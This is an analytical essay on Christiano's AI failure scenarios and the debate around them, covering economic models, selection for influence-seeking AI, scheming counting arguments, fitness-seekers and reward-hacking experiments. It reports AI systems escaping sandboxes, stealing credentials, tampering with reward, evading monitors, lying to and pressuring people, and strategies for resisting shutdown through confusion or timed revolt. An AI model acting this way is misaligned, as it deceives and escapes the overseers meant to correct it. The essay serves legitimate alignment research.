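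In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated AI farmers who trade hops and barley to make beer, then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expanding. Written principles guide their choices. Farmers whose principles only required sharing soon lost out to selfish ones. Those who also refused to trade with selfish farmers lasted longer, but they too collapsed. The farmers who lasted longest shared and enforced sharing only when they had a large majority.

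Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, tests Hanson's assumption that losses grow in proportion to output more directly. In his model, each firm's AI divides its computing capacity, A, between useful work and a task that only earns it a better score, such as passing tests without writing working software. If it diverts an amount b, its payoff is

J = mΠ(A − b) + f(b)

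where Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the value the AI puts on the score. The factor m is the share of profit that people expect to keep once they allow for a disaster that would hit every firm. The more all the AI agents divert, the more likely the disaster is.

Prices encourage the AI to do honest work. When the supply of useful AI work shrinks, wages fall and each remaining unit becomes more profitable, so an AI that cares at all about profit has more reason to do some. The risk of disaster weakens this incentive because it reduces the profit people expect to keep but not the score.

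In Pinter's main example, with a capacity of 1, these forces balance at diversion levels of about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87. His formula puts the chance of a disaster that destroys 99% of output at about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. The firms and the AI are the same in both cases, but each AI does better by working honestly only when it expects the others to divert little. A change in these expectations can therefore make losses jump, even if nobody delegates more work.

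The model also gives Hanson some support. If the AI puts little enough weight on the score, it never diverts anything, even though its goals are still wrong. The risk feedback disappears if a disaster would reduce the score as much as the profit. Pinter asked leading AI systems to suggest realistic values for a simple version of the economy, and their central answers implied one outcome with fairly little diversion. Those answers are guesses by the kind of system the model describes, so they are weak evidence.

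### What is left of the objection

Hanson's narrow claim has held up well. In none of these models is a smarter agent worse for its employer when nothing else changes, and two of the most alarming models don't involve intelligence. Christiano has also accepted that AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict. Claiming that every act of delegation in the scenario loses money therefore misstates both the economics and Christiano's current view.

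The problem is treating the other factors as fixed. Several items on Hanson's own list, such as hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate, are part of Christiano's scenario and could get worse as AI improves. The outcome of the contract depends on whether an AI gets better at doing the work faster than it gets better at seeming to have done it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier is a small example of seeming improving faster, since training made people approve of more answers but barely made the answers more correct.

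If inspection were cheap, the child's results would move back towards Hanson's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect inspection to become the scarce resource instead. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly with computing power, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Firms then profit from using AI whose work nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. They call the result a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured output and little human control. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same things. This is a theory, and the costs could turn out differently if AI helps people check work as much as it helps them produce it.

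Hanson's side also has a historical argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Carlier and Davidson's draft, noted that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and optimized harder for them, while life has kept getting better. For most of that time, though, people who understood the work could check it when a proxy looked wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Hanson has written elsewhere that people could live comfortably off their investments in a world run by robots, provided the robots respected their property. Christiano cares about who decides what happens, and he doubts that property rights would be secure, especially in space, where they are very weak. If a retired owner's income rose every year while the managers made all the decisions, that would be a success by Hanson's standard but already a large part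 of the failure by Christiano's.

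## How training could select systems that seek influence

Economic models of agency take the agent's goals as given, but a neural network agent's goals come from training. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that training could easily favour systems that seek influence.

Once models understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal, an influence-seeking system has a reason to do its assigned work well, because it gains responsibility by doing so. A system with exactly the goals its developers intended also does the work well. As long as good work is the best way to gain influence, both systems earn the same score, so developers can't use the score to distinguish them.

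Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Let a be the chance that an influence-seeking system scores well, and b the chance that a system with the intended goal does. Then

odds after selection = odds before selection × a/b

where the odds compare influence-seeking systems with intended ones. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 1 seeks influence, 9 have the intended goal, and 90 are too muddled to have more than a 1% chance of scoring well. If the other 10 always score well, about 11 candidates survive on average. The influence-seeker's share has risen from 1% to 9%, but the intended systems still outnumber it nine to one. Selection has favoured competence, and influence-seeking has come along with it.

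Further testing can lower the odds of selecting an intended system. Christiano warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Suppose intended and influence-seeking systems start out equally common, and each round of tests rejects a tenth of the remaining intended systems, because they report their mistakes, but none of the influence-seeking ones. After ten rounds, there is about one intended system for every three influence-seeking ones.

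Gradient descent changes one network a little at a time, whereas this arithmetic assumes that training chooses among finished systems. This difference may make influence-seeking less likely.

### How often would it happen?

Christiano is afraid because influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is very specific. A system's goal might be to keep running, to collect points in a game, or to fill data centres with some arbitrary pattern, and money and permissions would help with all of these. If training produces a goal more or less by accident, it seems more likely to be one of these many goals than the one people intended.

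Christiano finds it reassuring that training starts with simple systems and modifies the successful ones. A weak model would be bad at scheming for influence, so it would gain nothing by trying. By the time a model could scheme well, training may already have given it roughly the right goals.

But a roughly correct goal may not be enough. If a capable model still has an imperfect idea of its goal, training can raise its score either by improving that idea or by making the model seek influence slightly more. Christiano sees no reason for training to prefer the first change. The risk therefore depends on how good the model's goal is when it becomes able to strategize. Today's language models learn a great deal about what people want before developers train them on long tasks. This is mildly encouraging, though a system can understand what people want without adopting it as its own goal.

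Christiano considered it possible, though less likely, that training would almost always produce influence-seeking, even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He also didn't think the problem was specific to gradient descent. Engineers who repeatedly adjust an automated company and keep whatever works are running a similar search. He thought it might help to build systems out of steps that people understand, instead of training the whole system on its final result. But once influence-seeking systems exist, a complicated economy gives them more ways to expand.

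### Selection is different from usefulness

A simpler argument that AI will seek power is that power helps with almost any task. A commenter on the 2019 essay used the boat-racing game to object to Christiano's argument on roughly these grounds. The boat's goal was to collect power-ups. If good performance is the best way to gain influence, the boat should have finished the race properly so that its developers would trust it and leave the game running forever, but it didn't. The commenter thought the boat would behave the same way even if it had a detailed model of the world that included its supervisor, since manipulating a simulated supervisor wouldn't produce any simulated power-ups.

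Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, and through chance at the lowest level. He was less worried about a system that starts with a goal and works out that influence would serve it.

Different evidence would support each argument. If an AI seeks power because power is useful for its task, changing the task should change the behaviour. If training has selected for a tendency to seek power, the tendency should appear across many tasks, including those where power doesn't help.

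Much of the alarming behaviour seen in AI agents fits the argument from usefulness. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, and deliberately did badly on tests to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. But how much it deceived depended strongly on the goals in its instructions. Anthropic (2026) describes a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a programming library, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent was trying to gain power over him, but he was blocking its task, so the incident is poor evidence that training had selected for influence-seeking.

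### Immune systems

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the people or systems running them understand more than the influence-seekers do. An auditor, for example, can catch a corrupt official by knowing the accounts better than the official expects. If AI systems can outthink people, people have to automate the auditing. Developers would train the automated auditors and keep the ones that score well, so the auditors would face the same pressure towards influence-seeking. An influence-seeking system might even take control of the immune system and use it to gain more influence.

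Whether the machines would all end up on the same side, as this suggests, depends on what they want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers an AI that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor wants only a high score on its own current task, it gains nothing by covering up for the other copy and will report it. Selection could therefore produce monitors that have the wrong goal but still do their job.

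Redwood Research expects this protection to weaken as AI improves. If misbehaviour becomes too subtle for even careful people to recognise, a score-seeking monitor has no reason to expect a reward for reporting it. The other copy might also persuade the monitor that it will be able to reward silence later. Christiano's argument is strongest for monitors that want to stay in service. They have a further reason to keep quiet, because a serious report could lead the developers to withdraw every copy, including the monitor.

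### The dispute over counting goals

Christiano's point about the narrow target is a short version of what is now called the counting argument. In a long report, Joe Carlsmith applied it to *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power for some later purpose. A model that does well without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are in some sense more possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

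Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the network could give any answer from 0 to 19,998 for each pair it hasn't seen. Almost every way of filling in those answers gets nearly all of them wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but real networks learn to add.

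In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on anything new. These networks scored below 53% on new data, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for an ordinary network. They were close to the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow avoids them, however many there are.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer this rule gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing the line's two endpoints at random gives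 1/3, choosing its distance from the centre gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint gives 1/4. Which answer is right depends on how the line was drawn. Similarly, nobody can say how common a goal is without knowing how training picks goals.

Defenders, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, answer that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters, because training searches over those settings and many of them can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network with 1,000 adjustable bits is trained on examples of addition. Memorising the examples uses 900 bits, so at most 2¹⁰⁰ settings do it. A general rule for addition uses only 200 bits and leaves the other 800 free, so 2⁸⁰⁰ settings add correctly. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

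The same kind of count, applied to goals, can give either result. Suppose a system needs 500 bits to understand the world and make plans, whatever its goals are.

| | Bits needed for the motive | Settings that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, written out in full | 100 | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Scheming for any goal | 20 | 2⁴⁸⁰ |
| Intended goal, if the network already represents what people want | 10 | 2⁴⁹⁰ |

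Specifying a schemer takes 20 bits for the idea of behaving well as a means to something else, and the remaining bits can encode any goal. If the intended goal takes 100 bits, schemers vastly outnumber systems with that goal. If the network already represents what people want and the goal only has to point to that representation, systems with the intended goal outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Real training may also make some settings more likely than others, which a simple count leaves out.

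Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate part that could hold any goal. They think a network learns habits suited to different situations, and that people use the word "goal" to describe a pattern in its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given more plans to choose from, they expect the system to find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating theatre continually and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers. The failure they describe would still be alarming, but it belongs in Part I of Christiano's essay.

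The defenders have a better answer to the parody. Developers can confirm that a network has learned addition by testing it on new sums, but a schemer would also pass new tests as long as it could tell that passing was in its interest. In one experiment that a commenter cites, an AI agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. That is encouraging, but the agent was far too simple to fake good behavior because it was being watched.

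There are also reasons to think training might not produce schemers. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. One defender agreed that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its false account. He thought this mattered very little for a system already capable of long-term planning.

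Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't support this conclusion, because refuting a reason to expect schemers isn't evidence that schemers are rare. *Counting arguments in AI safety* concludes more carefully that people should study how training selects among goals. It notes that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Some form of training might produce AI that cares about people just as reliably, but it's also possible that none would.

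Christiano gave the counting argument as only one reason to fear influence-seeking systems, and he also gave a reason for reassurance. Without that argument, he has less reason to think such systems would be common, but a system that scores well could still be seeking influence.

### Systems that want to be selected

Redwood Research suggests that selection may favour a less ambitious motive than seeking influence. It calls a system a *fitness-seeker* if it wants to do well in training and evaluation, or wants something closely tied to that, such as being deployed. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where fitness means reproductive success.

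| System | What it wants | How far ahead it looks | Would it reveal itself for a high score now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A high score on the current task | The current task | Probably, if it believed the offer |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the system that does the work after release | Usually until the next selection, or through deployment | No |
| Long-term schemer | Something that requires lasting power | Often decades | No |

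Christiano's "influence-seeking" covers both of the last two rows. Redwood Research adds an even more short-sighted variety, which cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In reinforcement learning, this depends on the action's *return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that follow the action, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. When a task has only one reward, at the end, this system generally behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker. It might be safer, because almost nobody could take over the world with a single action, and its actions would have less reason to cooperate with one another.

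A long-term schemer has to reason that good performance serves its real goal, and that it should stop performing well when this is no longer true. During training, it never has a reason to stop. Redwood Research argues that the unused part of this reasoning might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker, a system that just wants to perform well. This is speculative, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. But if the argument is right, selection might favour something less dangerous than the systems Christiano had in mind.

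Reward-seekers should also be easier to find. Developers could run an "honest test" by truthfully offering an AI control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A reward-seeker would take the offer, even knowing that the developers would then refuse to release it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and an AI that had learned to expect traps might not believe it.

If developers respond to reward-seeking by training against every visible sign of it, they may get a system that has the intended goals, or one that aims to be kept and has learned not to show it. Redwood Research thinks competition could push companies to do this, because a company with a visibly misaligned model can release it anyway, keep training until the signs disappear, or fall behind. Christiano likewise argues that rewarding systems for seeming nice teaches them to seem nice, but here developers can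 see the problem at the start.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that motives may change after training. A system that wants a high score may have to work out what it wants when nobody is scoring it. A single copy working on a very ambitious task might adopt a long-term goal and pass it on through shared notes or memory. Short-term goals would be at a disadvantage compared with long-term ones, because a system that cares only about its current task has little reason to preserve that goal for later.

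### What experiments have found

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers let models cheat during training and then looked for other changes. Anthropic published an influential one, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in November 2025. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise its design in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). MacDiarmid's team trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share its developers' aims. Each of three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting.

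A purely score-seeking model would have no reason to help malicious people when nobody was scoring it. Pretending to share the developers' aims is consistent with influence-seeking, but the result looks more like a general turn towards bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may have taught the model to see cheating as part of a malicious character. If so, the model learned what kind of AI it was, which differs from the process Christiano describes.

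*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer case of score-seeking. The researchers trained a large Anthropic model with reinforcement learning on 80 coding and other environments that they knew it could cheat. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

In simulations based on real security incidents, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. It did this even after describing those systems as real. The model it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning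 expressed a strong desire for a high score.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. Its behaviour therefore fits the first row of the table above. An influence-seeking system that was hiding would also look aligned on ordinary tests, but it would be very unlikely to attack other companies' computers just for one score.

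Hacker-Opus also weakens the boat-race objection. A model whose only goal was to finish its task went far outside that task, because its environment included the computers that held the answers. It gained access and permissions along the way, but only as a means of finishing the task.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a milder result from two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They trained the models only with reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, and gave them no documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The trained models scored close to zero on all but one of six tests of wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The exception tested whether models interfere with monitoring, which Kimi had sometimes done before the training too.

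The researchers then tried to make the model's behavior worse by telling it, in very strong terms, never to cheat, while continuing to reward it for cheating. The cheating dropped briefly and came back, but the model still didn't misbehave more widely. In unfamiliar tasks, the trained models often tried the first trick they thought of and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward.

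Their training may have been too short, or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models and found some wider misbehaviour, but it was inconsistent and reached only about 4% to 12% in the strongest cases. The difference between Hacker-Opus and the open models could come from model size, how realistic the tasks were or the amount of training, and these experiments can't separate those factors.

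A model may also want high scores for different reasons. OpenAI points out that it may value a grader's approval for its own sake, or pursue it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Developers can't tell these motives apart by the score, which is Christiano's original problem in a new form. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, as long as the model writes down its real reasons. OpenAI also notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

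## How gradual dependence could turn into sudden loss of control

If influence-seeking systems score as well as good ones, developers will sometimes deploy both, and for years nobody may notice a difference. Part II of *What failure looks like* begins with such a period, then describes how it could end suddenly. During this period, influence-seeking systems gain power by being useful and looking harmless. For example, one that schedules operations for a hospital will schedule them well so that the hospital lets it order supplies too.

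### Small failures and missing warnings

Some systems misbehave early and visibly, like an automated company that runs off with the money, and people fix these failures as they occur. Christiano expects most people to understand that similar failures could happen on a larger scale, but to struggle to estimate the risk. Reducing it may also be expensive. Governments and companies may therefore wait for a clear warning shot, a failure bad enough to alarm everyone but mild enough to survive.

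Christiano argues that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the danger. A medium-sized failure happens only if a system is capable enough to do real damage but careless enough to try while people can still stop it. Each round of fixes removes careless systems and leaves the ones that wait until people can't stop them.

Failures that happen together also give less warning. Suppose a country runs 100 essential services on AI, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. If they fail independently, about one service fails per month, engineers get plenty of practice, and there is practically no chance that half of them fail at once. Now suppose all 100 run on copies of one model with a single hidden flaw, so that they fail together or not at all. The average is still one failure a month, but the country has a 55%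 chance of getting through its first five years without any. Until all 100 services failed at once, its safety record would look better than if they failed independently.

### Passing the point of recovery

Society could survive some correlated automation failures. In Christiano's account, the danger becomes serious once society could no longer recover from one, though he doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point. One rough test is whether people could take over the machines' work in the time they can manage without it.

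Suppose a city's shops hold four days of food and machines run its deliveries. If the machines failed while the haulage firms still employed people who could plan deliveries by hand, those people could get lorries moving again in two days. Ten years later, they have retired, the warehouses are too cramped for anyone to walk through, and restarting deliveries would take six weeks. At some point in those ten years, the city lost the ability to recover before its food ran out, with no visible sign of the change. The city could test whether it can still recover by switching the machines off for a week, but few mayors would agree to that. Christiano thinks people would need to make a deliberate, large-scale and possibly very expensive effort to stay robust to this kind of failure.

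After this point, the systems' incentives change. Earlier, people could have switched off a system that stopped cooperating and carried on without it. Now a system may gain more by controlling what is left after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate, so its behaviour can reverse even if its goals stay the same.

The LessWrong summary of the discussion connects this to the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. A reader who later reviewed the essay noted that Christiano's version happens piecemeal, in many systems across society, instead of in one superintelligence.

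### A shock and a cascade

Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a crisis uses up whatever margin for recovery is left. If a flood ruins half the food in the city's shops, people may no longer have time to repair a delivery failure that they could have repaired the week before. A crisis also creates local shocks that can set off the first failures.

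The flood or the war puts a few automated systems in circumstances their training didn't cover, and they make mistakes. Those mistakes make conditions stranger for other systems, which start to fail too. People make things worse because they are frightened and the usual incentives have stopped working. For example, a driver who doubts that anyone will pay him next week may stay at home. The LessWrong summary adds that people would depend on the failing systems, so they would have to leave them with a great deal of influence during the crisis.

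None of this requires an influence-seeking system at the start. Christiano says the immediate damage might look much like the breakdown of any other complicated system, or like a war, since many humans would probably sympathise with the AI side. But afterwards, powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

One reader reread the essay looking for examples of influence-seeking systems, found this part very vague, and came to think the scenario was less likely. The description of the cascade leaves out what the failing systems do and why people could recover from some shocks but not others. The reader asked whether AI would need to control the armed forces or basic infrastructure, and how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

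I think this criticism is fair. Christiano warns that any precise vision of the catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, which justifies not naming the system that fails first. But he still needs to explain why recovery fails, because the sudden ending depends on that. The food example offers one possible explanation for machines that stop working, but he says little about how machines would resist.

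### Orders that nobody carries out

People could also lose control without a visible disaster. As police forces, ministries and armies automate, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. Leaders keep their titles and formal authority, but one day a general gives an order and it isn't carried out.

Christiano expects panic and a strong response, but the response may run into the same problem. Suppose the general demands an inquiry. An automated staff office opens one, assigns it to another automated office, and reports a week later that it has corrected the fault. The minister orders the police to secure the base, but the dispatch software sends them somewhere else. At that point, Christiano writes, "the game may be up". He thinks similar bloodless revolutions are possible if influence-seeking systems work within the law, or by manipulation and deception.

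Leaders would have trouble discovering the problem in advance. An order tests their authority only if the systems wouldn't have done the same thing without it. If AI advisers have drafted every order for several years, leaders can learn very little about their authority from the fact that the systems obeyed them all.

### Why wouldn't the systems police each other?

In the comments, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police each other and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from that either, but it isn't likely unless the leaders have a strong way to coordinate and to hold each other to the deal afterwards.

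Wei Dai suggested several reasons why a powerful system might prefer a catastrophe anyway. It might expect people to organise eventually and take back their influence. It might be able to seize a lot of human property in the confusion. Or people might voluntarily give AI more power to deal with the emergency.

A simple inequality shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a system holds a share s of all influence and sees a chance r that people will take it away. If it revolts, it has a chance p of ending up with a share g, and otherwise it loses everything. On average it gains more influence by revolting if

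pg > (1 − r)s

These numbers are made up:

| System | s | r | g | Revolts if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and secure | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Large and secure | 30% | 10% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Large, expects to lose its power | 30% | 80% | 40% | 15% |

Ngo's argument describes the large, secure system well, since it needs very good odds before it will risk what it has. But if that system comes to expect that people will take its power away, it becomes more willing to revolt than the small one. This is a problem for reformers, because a credible plan to reduce AI's influence raises r. The chance of success, p, also depends on how many other systems revolt, and a crisis could raise p for all of them at once.

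Dai also replied that many agents can defect together without strong coordination. His example was the Chinese warlord era, when many military commanders came to rule their own territory in what he called a correlated "military commander failure". The Qing empire collapsed in 1911, and the army's commander, Yuan Shikai, became president of the new republic. He tried to restore the monarchy in 1915–16 and died soon afterwards. According to *A Tale of Two Warlords*, his death "unleashed the warlords", who quickly carved the country into nearly independent states. Vul (2015), in *The Cradle of Chaos*, dates the height of their power to 1916–28.

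The commanders didn't need a secret agreement, because the same event had changed the incentives for all of them. In a hypothetical group of ten AI systems that watch one another, one stops cooperating as soon as there is a shock, another once it sees one system stop, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. A single shock then makes all ten stop cooperating, even if they never communicate. But if the system that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only the first system stops. Two societies could therefore look almost identical but have very different risks, which may be why Christiano expects the level of risk to be so hard to determine.

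The warlords also illustrate a point on Ngo's side, because they already commanded armies when the central government lost control. Ngo replied to Dai that the main issue was whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

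Dai asked whether AI wouldn't eventually reach that level if alignment remained unsolved. The main alternative he could see was that influence-seeking systems would expect to gain control of most of the universe anyway and so would see no reason to cause disruption, which he considered almost as bad for humanity's long-run future. Ngo said he mostly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way. He thought systems would probably reach that level of power but was quite uncertain, because it depended on unknowns such as how many powerful systems were mostly aligned, whether attack or defence had the advantage, and whether influence-seeking systems were willing to gamble, as the inequality above assumes.

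### Agents that coordinated in 2026

Christiano's 2019 argument was about hypothetical systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a series of real incidents involving groups of AI agents at OpenAI. The agents began escaping their restrictions inside the company in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. They worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. They debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for the others.

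Two of the writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (username So8res), also wrote the 2025 book of the same name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their short account selects the most striking details. Even so, it makes the coordination objection weaker than it looked in 2019. Ngo thought AI systems would need a special mechanism to coordinate, and these agents coordinated a good deal. But they came from one company, which makes them a poor test of whether such a group could succeed against other powerful systems. The incidents were also not a correlated automation failure, because the services people depend on kept running while the agents did things nobody wanted.

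They do look like the medium-sized warning that Christiano feared might never come. In his November 2026 lectures in Toronto, which Wells quotes, he said that recent months had brought roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something really bad. But the warning was slow to reach the public, and a warning helps only if the people who could respond hear about it in time. OpenAI said little until the end of July, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, and in August it emerged that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

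### Who controls the armies

Carl Shulman thought the 2019 essay's wording obscured how the process ends. Dylan Matthews, in the Vox article discussed earlier, had concluded that the first half of the scenario leads to human irrelevance, and that in the second half society breaks down but persuasive machines keep giving advice. Shulman argued that by then any effective army would be robotic. AI systems in conflict with people would therefore control, or create, a military force that even a united humanity couldn't defeat, and could use it to take everything people own.

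Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He stood by the image of the ignored order. He was also reluctant to emphasise a robot army defeating a united humanity, because he expected humanity to lose in some easier way before such an army existed. Readers who picture such a war may also think that unity and stability solve the problem, when they only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI could act earlier in a divided world, but he still wanted readers to understand that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion, however it gets there.

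They differed more over Part I. Christiano didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern if the only problem was specifying goals, because developers could probably train AI to avoid killing people just by having humans rate videos of a plan's expected results. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

Shulman reminded Christiano that he had written about AI tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so he expected this protection to fail only quite late. His 2021 story, where machines do seize the sensors, is therefore more pessimistic on this point than the failure he considered typical. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and said this affected which failures seemed realistic to him. The more someone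 expects success, the more plausible they will find near misses compared with total failure.

"Late" might not be very late by the calendar. Christiano's estimate of about a year before an open takeover comes from this exchange. He expected technology to be changing very fast by then, and thought the exact length of that period would depend on how early alignment had gone wrong. He doubted that people who saw a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built to capture the sun's energy, in 2050 would care much about what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

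Shulman thought a world only half under human control would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo existing harms, such as social media that manipulates people into clicking. If they could no longer undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, in which several centres of power were closely balanced and AI took over only some of them. For example, AI might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army, and the AI-controlled and human-controlled states might then both survive.

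China's warlord era suggests that patchworks can last for a while. The warlords' heyday lasted about twelve years, and *A Tale of Two Warlords* notes that holdouts dominated remote frontier provinces until 1950. But the warlords were fairly evenly matched. Shulman's argument is stronger if whoever has the best AI can use it to improve itself further, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

### Turning people against each other

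Christiano agreed with Shulman that robot armies were an important part of Part II, but another commenter replied that AI might not need an army, because it could take over mostly by persuasion and much of any fighting could be between humans. Christiano described something similar in a November 2026 lecture. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". He said that if a government tried to shut AI down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. A person on the street wouldn't know whether the problem came from AI, from a government abusing it or from technology companies abusing it.

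An order to shut down an AI might fail because the people who must carry it out don't know what to believe. Suppose a government tells the power companies to cut off several data centres, and card payments stop working the same afternoon. Half the country hears that a rogue AI has attacked the banks, and the other half that the government did it to get through an unpopular election. The engineer who has to cut the power doesn't know which story is true. She may wait for someone to confirm the order, and the AI might need only a few hours.

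Christiano gave a small real example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026 (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). While trying to complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent lied to him and hid evidence of its actions. It also broke into his email and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. As in the matplotlib incident, the agent was trying to finish a task, so this is weak evidence of a general drive for influence. But it does show an AI inventing a human ally to put pressure on a real person, which is the tactic that worries Christiano.

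His 2026 account relies less on gradual dependence than the 2019 essay, in which people lose control because they can no longer manage without the machines. According to Gibbs, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. Patel reports him arguing that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. If progress is that fast, people could lose control even while a city still had its four days of food, its experienced dispatchers and the ability to run everything by hand.

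## Why people might not take control back, and how bad that would be

In the slow part of Christiano's scenario, people have years to change course, whereas a loss of control within months might leave them no time to act. Many suspect that something is wrong, yet they carry on. Unless something keeps them from changing course, the scenario is only a bad period that people eventually recover from.

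In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) asked how the world of Part I could end in lock-in, a state of society that people can no longer reverse, even if they regret it. He found five mechanisms that could cause lock-in.

### Five ways to get stuck

Whoever gives up an AI system first loses out to competitors who keep using it. Clarke gives the example of crime-prediction software, used by some American police departments, that is biased against people of colour. Budgets and reported crime are easier to measure than fairness. A police chief who sees the problem could replace the software with staff who think about each decision, but the staff would cost more, reported crime would probably rise, and the chief's career would suffer. All the chiefs might prefer that no department used the software, yet each would still keep it.

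Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, questioned this example in the comments. He wasn't sure that people who understood all the effects would choose more crime and human bias over less crime and biased software. Clarke accepted the point but added that using such software now could make its use normal by the time AI is powerful enough to do serious harm.

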